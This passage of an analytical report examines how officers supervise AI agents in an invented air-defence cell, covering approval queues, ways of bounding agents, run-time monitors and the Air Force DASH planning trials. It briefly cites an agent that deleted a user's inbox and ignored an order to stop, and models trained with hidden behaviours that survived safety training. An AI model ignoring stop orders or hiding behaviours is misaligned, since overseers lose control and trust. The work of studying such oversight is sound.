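Olsen and Wood first measured neglect time by placing a robot at random, giving it a goal and timing how long it ran before it got stuck. This overestimated how long people would leave robots alone, because users stepped in early when they expected trouble or did not trust the robot to cope. A supplier's figure for how long an agent can run unattended could well be too high for the same reason. With one type of robot, the estimated effort per robot was also about 40 per cent higher when people kept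 4.4 active than when they kept 1.6 active. Olsen and Wood attribute this to the extra work of monitoring robots and switching between them.

Cummings and Mitchell's experiment was closer to military work. Twelve people, most of them officers or officer trainees and none with operational experience of drones, each supervised four simulated drones attacking air defences. Each person used one of four versions of the planning software, ranging from a plain table to automation that armed and fired unless the person vetoed the action within 30 seconds.

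Most of the lost time came from people failing to notice that a drone needed them, which averaged 263.7 seconds. They spent 81.5 seconds working on problems, and drones waited 35.0 seconds for the person to finish with another drone. Some participants forgot to fire and left a drone circling, and others let one fly into a threat area. Including the waits cut the predicted number of drones one person could supervise by 36 to 67 per cent. The cut was 36 per cent even with the veto version, which should have needed the least attention.

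Another version was meant to reduce workload by highlighting busy periods ahead and recommending ways to reschedule. Under heavy workload, however, its users became fixated on improving the schedule and lost track of the drones.

Only three people used each version, and the simulation ran several times faster than real time, so these timings are unsuitable for planning in a real headquarters. However, noticing took the longest, which matters for the veto calculation because it is easy to treat noticing as almost instantaneous.

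In earlier simulations that Cummings and Mitchell cite, one person controlled 1 to 12 aircraft or 1 to 8 ground vehicles, depending on how autonomous the vehicles were. Swarms can be much larger, but the formula does not fit a swarm that a person commands as a group. Olsen and Wood mention autonomous swarms that need very little intervention because their task is programmed beforehand. A demonstration in which one person launches a hundred drones is therefore weak evidence that one person could deal with problems in even ten of them separately.

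Takeover time, the time a person needs to regain an accurate understanding before stepping in, is difficult to measure. Cummings and Mitchell could record when a participant selected a drone, but not when that participant understood its problem, so their 81.5 seconds covers both understanding and solving. In *The Effect of Situation Awareness Acquisition in Determining the Ratio of Operators*, a study of semi-autonomous vehicles, Scholtz separates the time to understand the situation from the time to intervene for different classes of intervention. The air-defence cell should do the same. An officer who has followed a track for several minutes may need much less than 40 seconds to understand a problem with it, while one who has just turned from another screen may need more.

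### Why queues grow before officers are fully busy

Requiring the cell's agent to wait for approval removes the veto problem but creates a queue. If an officer needs 90 seconds to check each recommendation, the 60 in a peak hour take 90 minutes. Two officers have 120 minutes between them, so approvals take 75 per cent of their time. That leaves each officer 15 minutes for everything else, including checking whether the radars still cover the south.

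Recommendations can queue even when officers appear to have a quarter of their capacity to spare, because raids do not arrive evenly. None would wait if each officer received one exactly every two minutes. But when three reach one officer together, the second waits 90 seconds and the third waits three minutes. Quiet minutes beforehand do not shorten these waits, because officers cannot check recommendations in advance.

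For a single officer, the standard queueing formula, which assumes that recommendations arrive at random and that checking times vary widely, gives the average wait:

average wait = checking time × busy share ÷ (1 − busy share)

When checks average 90 seconds, the average wait is 90 seconds if the officer is busy half the time, 270 seconds at 75 per cent and 810 seconds at 90 per cent. If every check took exactly 90 seconds, these waits would halve but still rise in the same way. *Delays in Landing of Air Traffic* builds on an earlier finding that the average delay at an airport also rises rapidly as arrivals approach its maximum capacity.

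At 75 per cent utilisation, the average recommendation waits four and a half minutes and takes another minute and a half to check. An aircraft flying at 250 metres per second covers 90 kilometres in those six minutes. Planners therefore have to check separately whether prior approval fits within the time available.

Under a common rule, people should not be busy more than 70 per cent of the time, and Cummings and Mitchell cite several studies for it. Lee, Kolling and Lewis, in *Workload Modeling using Time Windows and Utilization in an Air Traffic Control*, trace it to two studies that reached similar figures by looking at different effects. In 1978 Schmidt used a queueing model of air traffic control and found that delays before tasks were handled rose rapidly as controllers went from 65 to 75 per cent busy. In 2007 Cummings and Guerlain found that people's performance in redirecting cruise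 missiles fell significantly when they were busy more than 70 per cent of the time.

Lee and colleagues then ran their own test, in which 28 people with no air traffic experience set the speeds of incoming aircraft to prevent collisions. Errors rose steadily with workload. On the fitted line, people made errors in about 28 per cent of tasks when busy a third of the time, 33 per cent when busy 70 per cent of the time and 36 per cent at 90 per cent, with no sudden jump at 70 per cent. The participants were novices who worked for minutes at a stretch, so the test does not show how trained officers would perform over a long shift. Still, 70 per cent looks more like a useful warning level than a limit of human ability. The cell could get down to 70 per cent by cutting its recommendations from 60 an hour to 56, and so small a change is unlikely to make an unsafe workload safe.

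A short queue can also be a bad sign. If the officers began to approve each recommendation after 30 seconds, their load would fall to 25 per cent and the queue would almost disappear. They might have become faster at checking, or automation bias might have led them to stop checking.

### Comparing ways to reduce the load

The table applies the same queueing assumptions to the invented cell. In every row except the first, the officers share one queue, and whoever is free takes the next recommendation.

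| Arrangement | Share of time officers are busy | Average wait before checking starts |
|---|---|---|
| Two officers, a separate queue for each | 75% | 4 minutes 30 seconds |
| Two officers, one shared queue | 75% | 1 minute 56 seconds |
| Three officers | 50% | 14 seconds |
| Two officers, 40 recommendations an hour | 50% | 30 seconds |
| Two officers, 20 exceptions an hour at 3 minutes each | 50% | 1 minute |

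Sharing a queue takes almost no extra resources and more than halves the wait, because one officer no longer sits idle while the other has three recommendations to check. But an officer who has handled every recommendation about one group of aircraft understands the next one sooner, and a shared queue can send it to a colleague who hasn't seen the earlier ones.

Adding a third officer shortens the wait most, so it is the best remedy for the approval queue if the cell can find someone qualified. It would not have made the veto work, because each officer would still need 95 seconds and the window is only 60 seconds.

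Batching means an officer checks several related recommendations together. Suppose four aircraft arrive in formation, and checking them as a group takes four minutes instead of six. If the cell could handle all its recommendations this way, the officers would be busy 50 per cent of the time. But at an average of one recommendation a minute, the first in a batch waits about three minutes for the fourth to arrive. Batching therefore suits a plan for the next hour's radar coverage better than launches. Working in longer bursts need not harm accuracy. Lee and colleagues compared work periods of 75 to 240 seconds, with longer breaks before the longer periods, and found no significant difference in errors.

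With exception reporting, the agent acts on routine cases and brings only unusual ones to an officer. The table allows three minutes for each unusual case because the agent has already handled the easy ones. The cell now depends on the rule that defines "unusual". A friendly aircraft that the agent has confidently labelled as hostile may look routine. A rule that flags cases too readily brings back the queue, while one that requires clear evidence of trouble brings the officer in late, when the situation is already going wrong. The 36 per cent loss in Cummings and Mitchell's veto version also suggests that people watching for exceptions still overlook some.

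Slowing the agent down shortens the review queue by reducing the number of recommendations, and it can give supervisors more time to veto each one. It is also the remedy commanders are most likely to resist.

### Whether the fight requires the speed

Commanders have good reason to resist it, because in air defence the enemy sets much of the pace. At 90 seconds a check, two officers can approve at most 80 recommendations an hour, and an enemy who worked this out could send enough aircraft to exceed that limit. A cell that kept checking each recommendation carefully might then lose the airfield and the people the checks were meant to protect.

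Amoroso, Mauri and Tamburrini (2026), in *Warfare at AI Speed and the Extended Meaningful Human Control Problem*, accept that some time pressure is inherent, since a nuclear missile typically arrives less than 30 minutes after launch. But they doubt that faster AI warning would give leaders more time to decide. Even a very accurate system may occasionally report a nonexistent attack, and the consequences would be so severe that people would have to verify every warning. Verification could take as long as the AI had saved, or longer, particularly if nobody can tell how the system reached its conclusion. They offer no measurements, so the net effect is unknown. If an independent sensor could confirm a warning in one minute and the AI had saved three, leaders would still gain two minutes.

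They call other pressure "induced" because an organisation creates it by expecting people to keep up with a machine. Their example is the reported Israeli use of AI to propose targets in Gaza, where an unnamed source said that superiors judged staff by how many targets they produced. The staff there faced no equivalent of the incoming missile. Some targets may have been urgent, since a person can leave a building, but a quota applies equally to targets that were not urgent.

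To tell the two kinds of pressure apart, a commander can ask what would happen if a decision came ten minutes later. If a launch against an approaching aircraft came that late, bombs might hit the runway. Speed is then a real military need, and if officers cannot meet it, the commander has to set limits in advance or find more staff. Delaying a small revision to an interceptor plan that an officer has already approved would often have no effect. The cell's 60 recommendations an hour include such revisions. If 20 of the 60 could safely wait, the agent could hold them until the peak had passed, and the two officers would face the 40 an hour in the table. The average wait would fall from almost two minutes to 30 seconds, and the cell would respond faster to approaching aircraft.

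## Giving an agent its orders and limits

In the invented air-defence cell, an officer needs 95 seconds to stop a mistaken launch and has only 60. One remedy is for the commander to set limits in advance. The commander then has hours to think instead of seconds, but must make decisions about aircraft that nobody has seen yet. These limits can be written as anything from a box on a map to a paragraph of plain English, though looser forms leave more for the machine to fill in.

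### Fixed limits on place, time and target

The strictest method is to draw an area, set a start and end time, and describe the permitted targets in terms a sensor can measure. Within those limits, the agent chooses which aircraft to engage, when, and with which interceptor.

The cell's invented timings can help the commander decide where to draw the area. An officer takes 90 seconds to check a recommendation, and an attacker flying at 250 metres per second covers 22.5 kilometres in that time. If the check starts when the aircraft is 30 kilometres from the runway, the aircraft will be 7.5 kilometres away when the officer finishes, which leaves an interceptor 30 seconds to reach it. The commander might therefore require approval beyond 30 kilometres and let the agent launch by itself inside that ring during a raid. To protect friendly transports, which fly slowly, the commander could also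 limit the agent to engaging aircraft faster than 200 metres per second.

Limits like these are easy to test and enforce, but they fail because they stand in for hostility, which no sensor measures. The commander has to describe a hostile aircraft as "close, fast and not answering". A damaged friendly fighter hurrying home can fit that description, and a slow enemy drone does not. An enemy who works out the rule can send aircraft at 190 metres per second, slow enough to fall outside it, which leaves the officers to assess them.

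### Playbooks

Fixed limits do not specify how the agent should do its job. With a playbook, a person calls a play, which is a named plan, and adjusts its parameters, as a coach does in team sports. Miller and Parasuraman (2007) argue in *Designing for Flexible Interaction Between Humans and Automation* that the person and machine need a shared, hierarchical model of the task. The person can then call a whole play by name or specify a small part of it in detail.

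Miller's *Delegation Architectures* describes a prototype for planning missions by unmanned combat aircraft. An operator who chooses "Airfield Denial" must supply a target, a home base, a staging point and a rendezvous point. The planning software has a template in which the aircraft fly in, attack and fly out, perhaps after suppressing air defences. It fills in the rest, including which aircraft to use if the operator has not picked them. The operator can get a workable plan for several aircraft with as few as five selections, or can specify more details, such as whether they fly in formation. If the target is beyond the aircraft's range, the software has to report that no plan is possible.

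Miller treats that duty to report as part of delegation in general. A supervisor can give a subordinate a goal, a plan, things to avoid, things to include, or a set of priorities. For all of these except priorities, the subordinate must either comply or report that it cannot. An agent that delivers the nearest achievable result without saying so has failed in this duty, even if the result looks sensible.

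A play is quick to call because it leaves out what everyone is supposed to know. Miller (2014), in *Trust and Delegation*, calls this unstated background the "backplane". An American football captain who calls for a long pass does not have to tell the team not to shoot the opposing players. A machine may lack such assumptions. Suppose the invented cell has a play called "Screen North". A human radar crew would keep one radar pointing south without being asked, but the agent could turn them all north without contradicting the play.

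Miller wants designers to give machines more of this background explicitly, and to have software warn the supervisor before a play starts if the play would, for example, leave an aircraft with only the minimum fuel it needs to get home. But people can't write down an assumption until they notice it, so officers will probably find many of the missing assumptions during exercises.

### Advance control directives

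A person still has to call the plays in a playbook. *Meaningful human command* (Devitt, 2023) proposes an advance control directive for systems that are out of contact, or that act too fast or too slowly for a person to follow. The directive is modelled on the documents in which patients record what treatment they would want if they could no longer decide.

Most of the work on a directive comes before anyone signs it. The commander, lawyers, technical experts and simulation specialists go through scenarios together, slowing down fast operations and speeding up slow ones until people can follow each decision. The commander then decides which actions to authorise and what should trigger them. Devitt suggests the directive also cover the system's weaknesses, the terrain and weather in which the directive applies, how much risk the commander will accept, who is responsible for each function,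 and the records the system must keep. In operation, the system compares its sensor data with the scenarios in the directive and carries out the authorised response.

The commander also has to think about inaction. Devitt asks whether an autonomous vessel should help a stranded boat if that means revealing its own position. If the directive doesn't mention stranded boats, the vessel will probably sail on, so the omission is in effect a decision not to help.

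Devitt acknowledges that the medical precedent is discouraging. Advance care directives have helped some patients, but she cites extensive evidence that they fail to affect the outcomes that matter. Conditions near the end of life change quickly, and few conversations go deep enough to cover what actually happens. She also cites the Falklands War, where a detailed, phased plan nearly led to disaster for the British at Goose Green.

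Devitt answers that designers can restrict a machine to functions that people can plan for, and that the machine cannot change its mind about the agreement. The restriction is plausible for a torpedo with one job. The claim about changing its mind is weaker for an agent that keeps a memory, since its effective goals may drift during use. Directives remain a proposal, and Devitt reports no trial of one.

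### Orders in plain language

A language-model agent can take its orders in ordinary words. The commander states a purpose and some constraints, and the model interprets them, breaks the task into steps and picks the tools. This method takes the least preparation and can cover situations that nobody listed, but it gives the machine the most opportunities to make mistakes.

Nichols (2026), in *Stop Using AI. Start Commanding It*, an essay for the website War on the Rocks, argues from experience that agents can receive a commander's intent. He is a US Air Force cyber officer who runs dozens of agents at home as a hobby, to buy underpriced AI hardware before scalpers do. He writes that he failed at conveying intent before he learned how. Only his own money is at risk and nobody audits him, so his experience shows that a practised person can convey intent to agents when mistakes do little harm.

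CNAS (2026), a Washington think tank, describes how a Meta safety researcher's agent rapidly deleted her inbox and carried on when she asked it to stop. Such an agent treats a typed order to stop as more text to interpret, so the order may not work unless some other mechanism enforces it.

Misreadings can also go unnoticed. Suppose the cell's commander writes, "Keep the runway open until the transports have landed." The agent might hold back every interceptor for the runway and leave the fuel depot undefended. It might also stop defending the airfield once the last transport lands. Armies guard against this with a back brief, in which the subordinate repeats the order in their own words. Language models are very good at restating text, so a fluent back brief from one is weak evidence that it has understood the order. Officers would learn more by describing awkward cases and asking the agent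 what it would do in each, although its answers may not match its later behaviour.

### Turning intent into weights

Commanders can also express intent as numbers. Miller describes an interface in which a commander's priorities become rules for scoring possible outcomes. Software then uses these rules to allocate battlefield communications capacity.

Annett and Giordano, the National Defense University researchers, extend the idea to command as a whole in Breaking Defense's *Synthesized Command & Control* (2026), which presents their own views and not the university's. Because algorithms may already have narrowed the options before a person reviews them, the two researchers want people to exercise authority continuously through constraints and weights set in the software beforehand, instead of relying on final approval.

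They borrow the mathematics of filters. A(f) is the agent's activity, sorted by how quickly its parts change. Purpose and policy change slowly, while reactions to local events change fast. W(f) is the weight that each part gets under current conditions, and applying it to A(f) gives S(f), the behaviour that results. If W works like an ordinary filter, then:

S(f) = W(f) × A(f)

With a weight of 1 on slow parts and 0.2 on fast ones, the cell's agent would stick to its search pattern and react only weakly to each new blip. During a raid, the commander might raise the weight on fast parts.

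This suits continuous behaviour such as steering radars, but is hard to apply to a launch, which happens once and has no obvious frequency. A low weight also makes an action weaker or rarer without ruling it out. Annett and Giordano offer no method for deriving the weights from an order and report no test. The caption of their diagram defines S(f) as supervisory constraints, but their text gives it a different meaning.

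Other versions of the proposal are more concrete. Annett and Giordano have also called for compulsory human checkpoints at set escalation thresholds and for auditable logs. INSS's *Autonomous artificial intelligence in armed conflict*, from the university's strategic studies institute, gives software more latitude in sorting intelligence but requires immediate human approval for designating and engaging targets. In that version, continuous governance supplements final approval rather than replacing it.

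### Checking actions while the agent runs

To rule an action out, a commander needs a mechanism that does not depend on the agent's reading of the order. Run-time assurance is a separate, simpler mechanism that checks a system's actions while it runs and blocks or replaces those outside set limits. It works in three steps:

1. Monitor. The mechanism reads the state of the system and the action that the agent is about to take.
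2. Boundary test. It calculates whether the action would cross a limit, or would leave too little time to prevent a crossing.
3. Switch. If so, it blocks the action and hands control to a simple fallback that engineers have tested thoroughly.

Designers have to set the boundary early enough for the fallback to work. Suppose no sector in the invented cell may go unwatched for more than 30 seconds, and a radar takes 8 seconds to turn back. The monitor must then act by 22 seconds, because a radar that started turning at 30 would be 8 seconds too late.

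The monitor does not have to interpret the agent's reasoning, so engineers can keep it simple enough to test far more completely than the agent. It also stays the same when the agent's memory changes. Richard and colleagues include such run-time constraints among the narrower assurance claims that testers could still support for agents if the methods mature.

The F-16 fighter has carried such a mechanism for more than a decade. Its Automatic Ground Collision Avoidance System (Auto GCAS) compares the aircraft's predicted path with a stored map of the terrain. If a crash is imminent, it takes control, rolls the aircraft upright and pulls up. The pilot does not have to act but can override it, according to Defence Blog. Air & Space Forces Magazine describes how it saved an allied pilot who had lost consciousness during a training manoeuvre. Air Combat Command lists a requirement that it activate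 only when necessary to prevent a collision, which matters because pilots would soon tire of a system that took control unnecessarily.

Air Force Research Laboratory's *Automatic Ground Collision Avoidance* credits the system with saving 12 pilots and 11 aircraft since September 2014. Lockheed Martin's *Auto GCAS* gives the count as 13 pilots and 12 F-16s. The laboratory attributes 75 per cent of F-16 fatalities to pilots flying into terrain, and says the system can prevent 98 per cent of these accidents. The 98 per cent figure is a claim about capability rather than a count of actual events, and neither organisation compares the saves with crashes that the system failed to prevent. Even so, the evidence for this system is much stronger than any for directives or plain-language orders.

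Auto GCAS has a fallback that is nearly always safe, because an aircraft about to hit the ground should climb. The cell has no equivalent for launches. Blocking a launch saves the crew if the target is a friendly transport, but lets the target bomb the runway if it is a bomber. The radar rule is better suited to such a fallback, since turning one radar back to the south rarely does much harm.

### Why proportionality is harder to encode than height

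Proportionality is harder to assess than height above the ground, because instruments cannot measure it and an adversary may try to deceive whoever is assessing it. This rule of the law of armed conflict forbids attacks that would cause civilian harm excessive in relation to the expected military advantage. The harm and the advantage have no common unit, both must be forecast, and the advantage depends on the commander's wider plan. Devitt points out that commanders have a legal duty to make this assessment themselves, and that tribunals compare it with what a "reasonable military commander" would have concluded.

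A programmer could cap expected civilian deaths at two per attack. That cap would allow an attack expected to kill two civilians even if the target were unimportant, and would forbid one expected to kill three even if it would save hundreds of people.

The inputs are uncertain as well. Devitt gives the example of a vision system that reports 95 per cent confidence that it sees an enemy truck. The figure measures how well the image fits the system's model, and cardboard cut-outs of wheels might fit it too.

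Commanders can still encode the result of a judgement they have already made. The cell's commander might conclude that no interception tonight would justify dropping debris on the nearby town, and mark the town as a forbidden area. The monitor then only has to enforce that boundary, because the commander has already made the proportionality judgement.

### A sample order for the air-defence cell

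This invented order covers two hours, from 04:00 to 06:00, in which the commander expects a raid.

1. Purpose. Keep the runway usable until six friendly transports have landed, which should be by 05:40. If interceptors run short, protect the runway before the fuel depot.
2. Permitted without approval. Move any radar. Launch at an aircraft only if the commander has declared a raid and the aircraft is within 30 kilometres, is approaching at more than 200 metres per second, does not answer the identification signal, appears on two independent sensors and matches nothing on the flight list.
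3. Prohibited. Do not leave any sector unwatched for more than 30 seconds. Do not launch where debris could fall on the town. Do not use the last two interceptors without approval. Do not pass launch authority to another agent.
4. Ask an officer. Ask before any other launch, when sensors disagree, when the flight list is unavailable, or when you cannot achieve the purpose within these limits. Until an officer answers, keep tracking and do not launch.
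5. If communications fail. Silence is not approval. Authority to launch under paragraph 2 continues for three minutes after the last contact with an officer, then ends. Keep moving radars, record every action and report when contact returns.
6. Expiry. This order ends at 06:00, or earlier if the commander cancels it or anyone changes the agent's software, tools or data sources.

The friendly transport with the broken transponder is safe under this order, because it flies too slowly and is on the flight list. But during a declared raid, a friendly fighter with the same fault could meet every condition for a launch if it returned at speed from an unplanned diversion. The commander should know this before signing, and can tell friendly squadrons to slow down before they come within 30 kilometres.

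A separate monitor can enforce most of paragraphs 2, 3, 5 and 6 with clocks, maps and counters. It cannot enforce the word "usable" in paragraph 1, and the agent has to interpret that word itself. This is tolerable because an agent that misreads it can only choose badly among actions that the other paragraphs allow.

The paragraph on communications is the hardest to get right. Miller notes that drones already have default behaviours, such as returning to a set point when they lose the control signal, but an airfield's defences have nowhere to return to. The enemy may also have caused the failure by jamming the link. If losing contact gave the agent more freedom, jamming would allow it to make launches that an officer should have approved, but if all launches ended at once, jamming would disarm the cell. The three-minute limit is a compromise. An attacker flying at 250 metres per second covers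 45 kilometres in that time, so the agent can deal with aircraft that were already close when the link failed, but has no authority against a later wave.

### Subordinates or tools

Whether an agent should ever go beyond such an order depends partly on what kind of thing it is. In *Meaningful Human Command*, Hepworth, Assaad and colleagues (2026) want armed forces to treat autonomous machines much as they treat subordinate units. They object to the standard of meaningful human control, which is defined in various ways but requires people to have enough understanding of a system, and enough power over it, to answer for what it does. In their view, this standard demands so much oversight that it defeats the purpose of autonomy, and it relies on links that an enemy can jam. Armies already assign responsibility through command, without watching every subordinate. Hepworth and colleagues therefore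 prefer "meaningful human command", a term introduced by Devitt, which they base on mission command.

They support this by going through Western forces' principles of mission command. In 2020, R. J. Bunker assessed for the Association of the United States Army how far each principle applied to machines, and they revised his answers.

| Principle | Listed by | Applies to machines? Bunker | Applies to machines? Hepworth and colleagues |
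|---|---|---|---|
| Mutual trust | NATO, Australia, US, UK, Canada | No | No |
| Shared understanding | NATO, Australia, US, UK, Canada | Yes and no | Yes, as functional confidence |
| Commander's intent | Australia, US, UK, New Zealand, Canada | Yes and no | Yes |
| Mission orders | Australia, US, Canada | Yes and no | Yes |
| Disciplined initiative | Australia, US, Canada | Yes and no | Yes, within functional bounds |
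| Risk acceptance | Australia, US, Canada | Yes | Yes |

The revisions rely heavily on a fictional story. A commander sends a wounded soldier to hospital in an autonomous vehicle, orders it to put concealment before speed, and tells it to send a recommendation if a change of route would add more than 5 per cent to the journey time. A fallen tree blocks the track, and the detour would add 7 per cent. The vehicle reports this, but the message does not get through, so it takes the detour. The commander learns of the detour partway through and approves it.

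Hepworth and colleagues present this as disciplined initiative. But the machine also exceeds its limit because the order had no rule for lost communications, and the scenario ends well because they wrote it that way. They acknowledge elsewhere that researchers measure shared understanding only from the human side, and that nobody has defined the machine's share. The "yes" for shared understanding is therefore a design goal.

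Nichols goes further and thinks the Pentagon should command AI instead of talking about "using" it. Commanders would qualify agents for particular missions and learn to trust them by watching how they perform when cut off. Units would run models they control, because a vendor's remote service can fail or the vendor can get into a dispute with the government. He wants agents qualified task by task because their abilities are so uneven. In tests by METR, a nonprofit that measures AI capabilities, Claude Mythos Preview completed a 30-hour robotics task in all six attempts but failed twice on a ten-second task. He proposes year-long pilots, each staffed by ten people and otherwise only agents. They would begin with intelligence and cyber operations and would not involve physical force.

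Lacey (2026), in *Humanity's Last Order*, predicts that any military that keeps humans in or on the loop will lose. The prediction assumes AI that matches people at every cognitive task, so it gives today's commanders little reason to stop requiring human approval.

One objection to calling agents subordinates is that a machine cannot hold responsibility, which Nichols concedes. A service can retrain, relieve or punish a person who fails, but an agent has no career to end, so its share of the responsibility falls on the commander. Hepworth and colleagues reply that someone is always responsible, because human decisions lead to every deployment. However the law assigns liability, this only partly answers the objection. Devitt's conditions for moral responsibility include knowing the relevant facts and being able to foresee the consequences. A commander whose agent misreads an order in a way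 nobody could have predicted may be answerable for the result without meeting those conditions.

Misread intent is also more dangerous in agents than in people, because a flaw in a shared model can affect every agent that runs on it, whereas a lieutenant who misunderstands an order affects one platoon. Nichols raises this risk himself, citing an experiment in which Anthropic trained models with hidden behaviours that survived safety training. Miller could still write in 2014 that machines had the advantage of never trying to mislead their supervisors. Nichols proposes retesting and retraining the shared model, and using foreign models only where a single hidden failure would be survivable.

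The word "subordinate" can also mislead the people who use it. Hepworth and colleagues imagine a supply vehicle that keeps following the platoon sergeant because of a quirk in its training. The soldiers mistake this for loyalty and start treating the vehicle like a military dog. An officer who sees loyalty in an agent may well check it less.

In practice the two sides agree on a good deal, since Nichols and Hepworth both want written bounds, prior testing and a human who owns the outcome. They differ from a stricter view mainly over what an agent should do when its orders do not fit the situation. People expect a good subordinate to improvise and a safe machine to stop, but the cell's commander can choose between the two for each function. If a radar breaks down, the agent can improvise a new search pattern, because an officer can reverse it. If an aircraft meets all but one of the conditions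 for a launch, the agent should ask, and hold fire if nobody answers.

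## Presenting options to the commander

The sample order for the invented air-defence cell requires the agent to ask an officer before most launches. The officer usually has time to check only one screen before answering. The agent selects what that screen shows and may leave out something the officer needs.

### From sensor data to the screen

In *AI Decision Support Systems*, Rosen and Anderson-Samways describe how AI agents might produce a targeting recommendation. The agents combine intercepted enemy messages, civilians' social media posts and satellite images of hidden vehicles. Analysts receive a ranked list of targets, each with a confidence level, sources and an estimate of civilian harm. An analyst picks a target and asks for ways to strike it. When the target prepares to move, the analyst asks for options that use only forces already on station. The new option comes with a note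 that the available munition has a larger blast radius.

This illustrates a system working well, and the note about the blast is just what a commander needs. In the invented cell, though, a similar sequence could lose information in four ways.

If a passive sensor disagrees with the radar, the agent may discard the passive sensor's reading as noise. The officer then sees one clean track, which looks the same as a track on which every sensor agreed.

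An officer may mistake an agent's inference for a measurement if the display shows both in the same type on the same line. For example, radar measures an aircraft's distance, but the agent infers that the aircraft is hostile.

The agent may never generate the best option. Its task is to propose interceptors, so it will not suggest calling the pilot on the emergency frequency or waiting for another radar to turn unless somebody has added those options. An officer comparing three interceptors may not notice that every option on the screen involves launching one.

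Finally, the agent may reduce several kinds of uncertainty to one score. Suppose it multiplies a 99 per cent chance that the track is a real aircraft, an 80 per cent chance that the aircraft is hostile and a 95 per cent chance that the interceptor will hit:

0.99 × 0.80 × 0.95 = 0.75

Swapping the last two estimates leaves the score at 75 per cent. In the first case, there is a one in five chance that the aircraft is not hostile, so the officer should look for more evidence. In the second, that chance is one in twenty and the interceptor is the weak point, so the officer might send two.

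### The DASH experiments

The US Air Force has run the best-publicised trials of AI-generated options, called Decision Advantage Sprints for Human-Machine Teaming (DASH). In each two-week sprint in Las Vegas, software teams build tools alongside battle managers, who direct aircraft and weapons during a fight, and then test the tools in a simulated battle.

Deb Henley, who works in Air Force public affairs, wrote the official accounts of two of the 2025 rounds. *Air Force DASH sprint pioneers human-machine teaming for faster battle management decisions* (Henley, 2025) covers the first, and *Human-machine teaming in battle management* (Henley, 2026) covers the third. *Air Force Experiments With AI, Boosts Battle Management Speed, Accuracy* (U.S. Department of War, 2025) is the official account of the second.

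| Round | Task | Software teams | Reported speed | Reported quality |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DASH 1, April 2025 | List what crews could do about an object, from attack to rescue | Four companies and one military team | Decisions seven times faster | Three times as many valid solutions, errors on par with people's |
| DASH 2, July 2025 | Choose the best weapon system to destroy a target | Six companies and one military team | Recommendations in under 10 seconds | 30 times as many options, accuracy on par with people's |
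| DASH 3, September 2025 | Draw up a full course of action | Six companies and one military team | Under a minute, against about 19 minutes for people | 97 per cent workable from the best tool, 48 per cent from people |

Canadians joined the American battle managers in the first round, and Canadians and Britons did so in the third.

The tools drafted options much faster than people did, though the ratio depends on how it is calculated. Breaking Defense's *Air Force AI writes battle plans faster than humans can* (2025) quotes Major General Robert Claude, who works on the programme, as saying that in DASH 2 people produced three plans in about 16 minutes and the software produced ten in roughly eight seconds. By those figures, the software was 120 times faster overall and 400 times faster per plan. DefenseScoop's *AI tools accelerated battle management decisions during latest Air Force DASH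 wargame* (2025) reports a sixteen-fold gain, according to Colonel John Ohlund, who directs the programme, and cites one participant who put the unaided time at about 10 minutes.

Someone still has to check the drafts. At 90 seconds each, the invented cell would need 15 minutes to check ten plans, almost as long as the people in DASH 2 needed to write three. Two companies' tools each produced over 6,000 solutions to about 20 problems, or roughly 300 per problem. Nobody will read 300 plans, so the ranking largely determines which plan is chosen. In SIGNAL Media's *Navigating ‘Human-in-the-Loop’ and ‘Human-on-the-Loop’*, Ohlund describes a person as on the loop when the computer makes, sorts and prioritises the recommendations and the person just makes some final decisions. By the usual definition that person is still in the loop, but has a much smaller part in the decision.

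The errors in DASH 2 were hard to spot. The general said that the plans "weren't necessarily completely viable". His example, in The War Zone's *Air Force AI Targeting Tests Show Promise, Despite Hallucinations*, was an infrared-guided weapon proposed without accounting for cloud cover. About 70 per cent of one tool's recommendations were valid, and Ohlund said that a single fix would have raised the figure above 90 per cent.

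A tool that usually produces workable plans can still present a bad one. If each plan is sound 97 per cent of the time and errors are independent, a list of ten will contain at least one bad plan 26 per cent of the time. If each plan is sound only 70 per cent of the time, that figure rises to 97 per cent. In practice errors probably cluster, because a tool that ignores cloud cover will get every option that relies on infrared wrong. Fewer lists would then contain a bad plan, but those that did might contain several, and comparing the options would not reveal the fault.

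### What the Air Force's figures can support

Ohlund qualified the DASH 3 result, 97 per cent for the machine against 48 for the human operators, in Breaking Defense's *Air Force says AI tools outperform human planners in ‘battle management’ experiment* (2026). The organisers had deliberately set problems outside the operators' normal training and put the operators under time pressure. One participant was a junior airman with two years' training and no experience of electronic warfare. The operators also had to use unclassified stand-ins for the data they knew. Everyone received about 20 pages of briefing documents, which the software retained but people forgot under pressure. The company behind the best tool had cleaned up every spreadsheet and translated the narrative parts for its software beforehand. None of the tools was ready for operational use, and generating courses of action is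 one of 13 steps towards an executable plan.

The simulation in DASH 3 also did not fully include weather, so staff introduced airfield closures and delays by hand. The 97 per cent figure therefore does not show that developers had fixed the kind of mistake the general described after DASH 2.

A trial like this is good evidence that software can do the task, and it can show developers what to fix, but it is weaker evidence that a headquarters would decide better. In DASH 1, the battle managers ran the unaided scenario first and a similar one with the tools afterwards, so part of the improvement may have come from practice. Having half the crews start with the tools would have largely removed that problem. The DASH 3 comparison is between the best of several tools and typical human performance, and the Air Force has not published the other tools' scores. Its accounts also omit the number of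 plans assessed, the criteria for "viable" and how often operators rejected a bad option. A commander needs that last figure most, because human approval is a safeguard only if the approver catches bad plans. The Air Force also has an interest in promoting its programme, although its officers were fairly open about the tools' faults.

The 2026 rounds have not filled these gaps. In May, six companies and a military team linked the three tasks from 2025 into one sequence, and Space Force personnel joined the crews. Henley's *Space Force integrates with Air Force in AI sprint* quotes a captain who said his team had needed 50 minutes to an hour for one tasking a week earlier and could now complete five or six. The team had also had less practice a week earlier. DefenseScoop's *Air Force, Space Force combine multiple AI tools* (2026) quotes Ohlund as saying that the data were still being analyzed.

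Linking tools can compound their errors. If three linked tools each gave valid output 90 per cent of the time, independently, the whole sequence would be valid only 73 per cent of the time. The Air Force has released no such figure. Henley describes a later round of the experiments in *DAF accelerates joint C2 with AI, Space Force integration*, and ExecutiveGov covered it in September in *DAF Advances AI, C2 Modernization in Latest DASH Experiment*. Crews again ran the scenarios with and without tools, but the official account gives no results for speed or quality. Ohlund said the experiments were moving towards ambiguous problems with no perfect answer. Such problems would test the tools harder, but would also make it harder to judge whether an option is "viable".

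### Two wargames at the Army War College

DASH mostly measured what the tools produced. Wilcox and Metcalf (2026), in *AI Command and Staff*, describe how a recommendation affected the people who received it. On 18 July 2025, students on a US Army War College course for theatre-level staff played a game set in the Pacific. One team could use Donovan, a planning assistant from Scale AI that ran OpenAI's GPT-4o on a classified network. The instructors discouraged its use at the start because of earlier experiments, but the team asked it for solutions as soon as the instructors allowed it.

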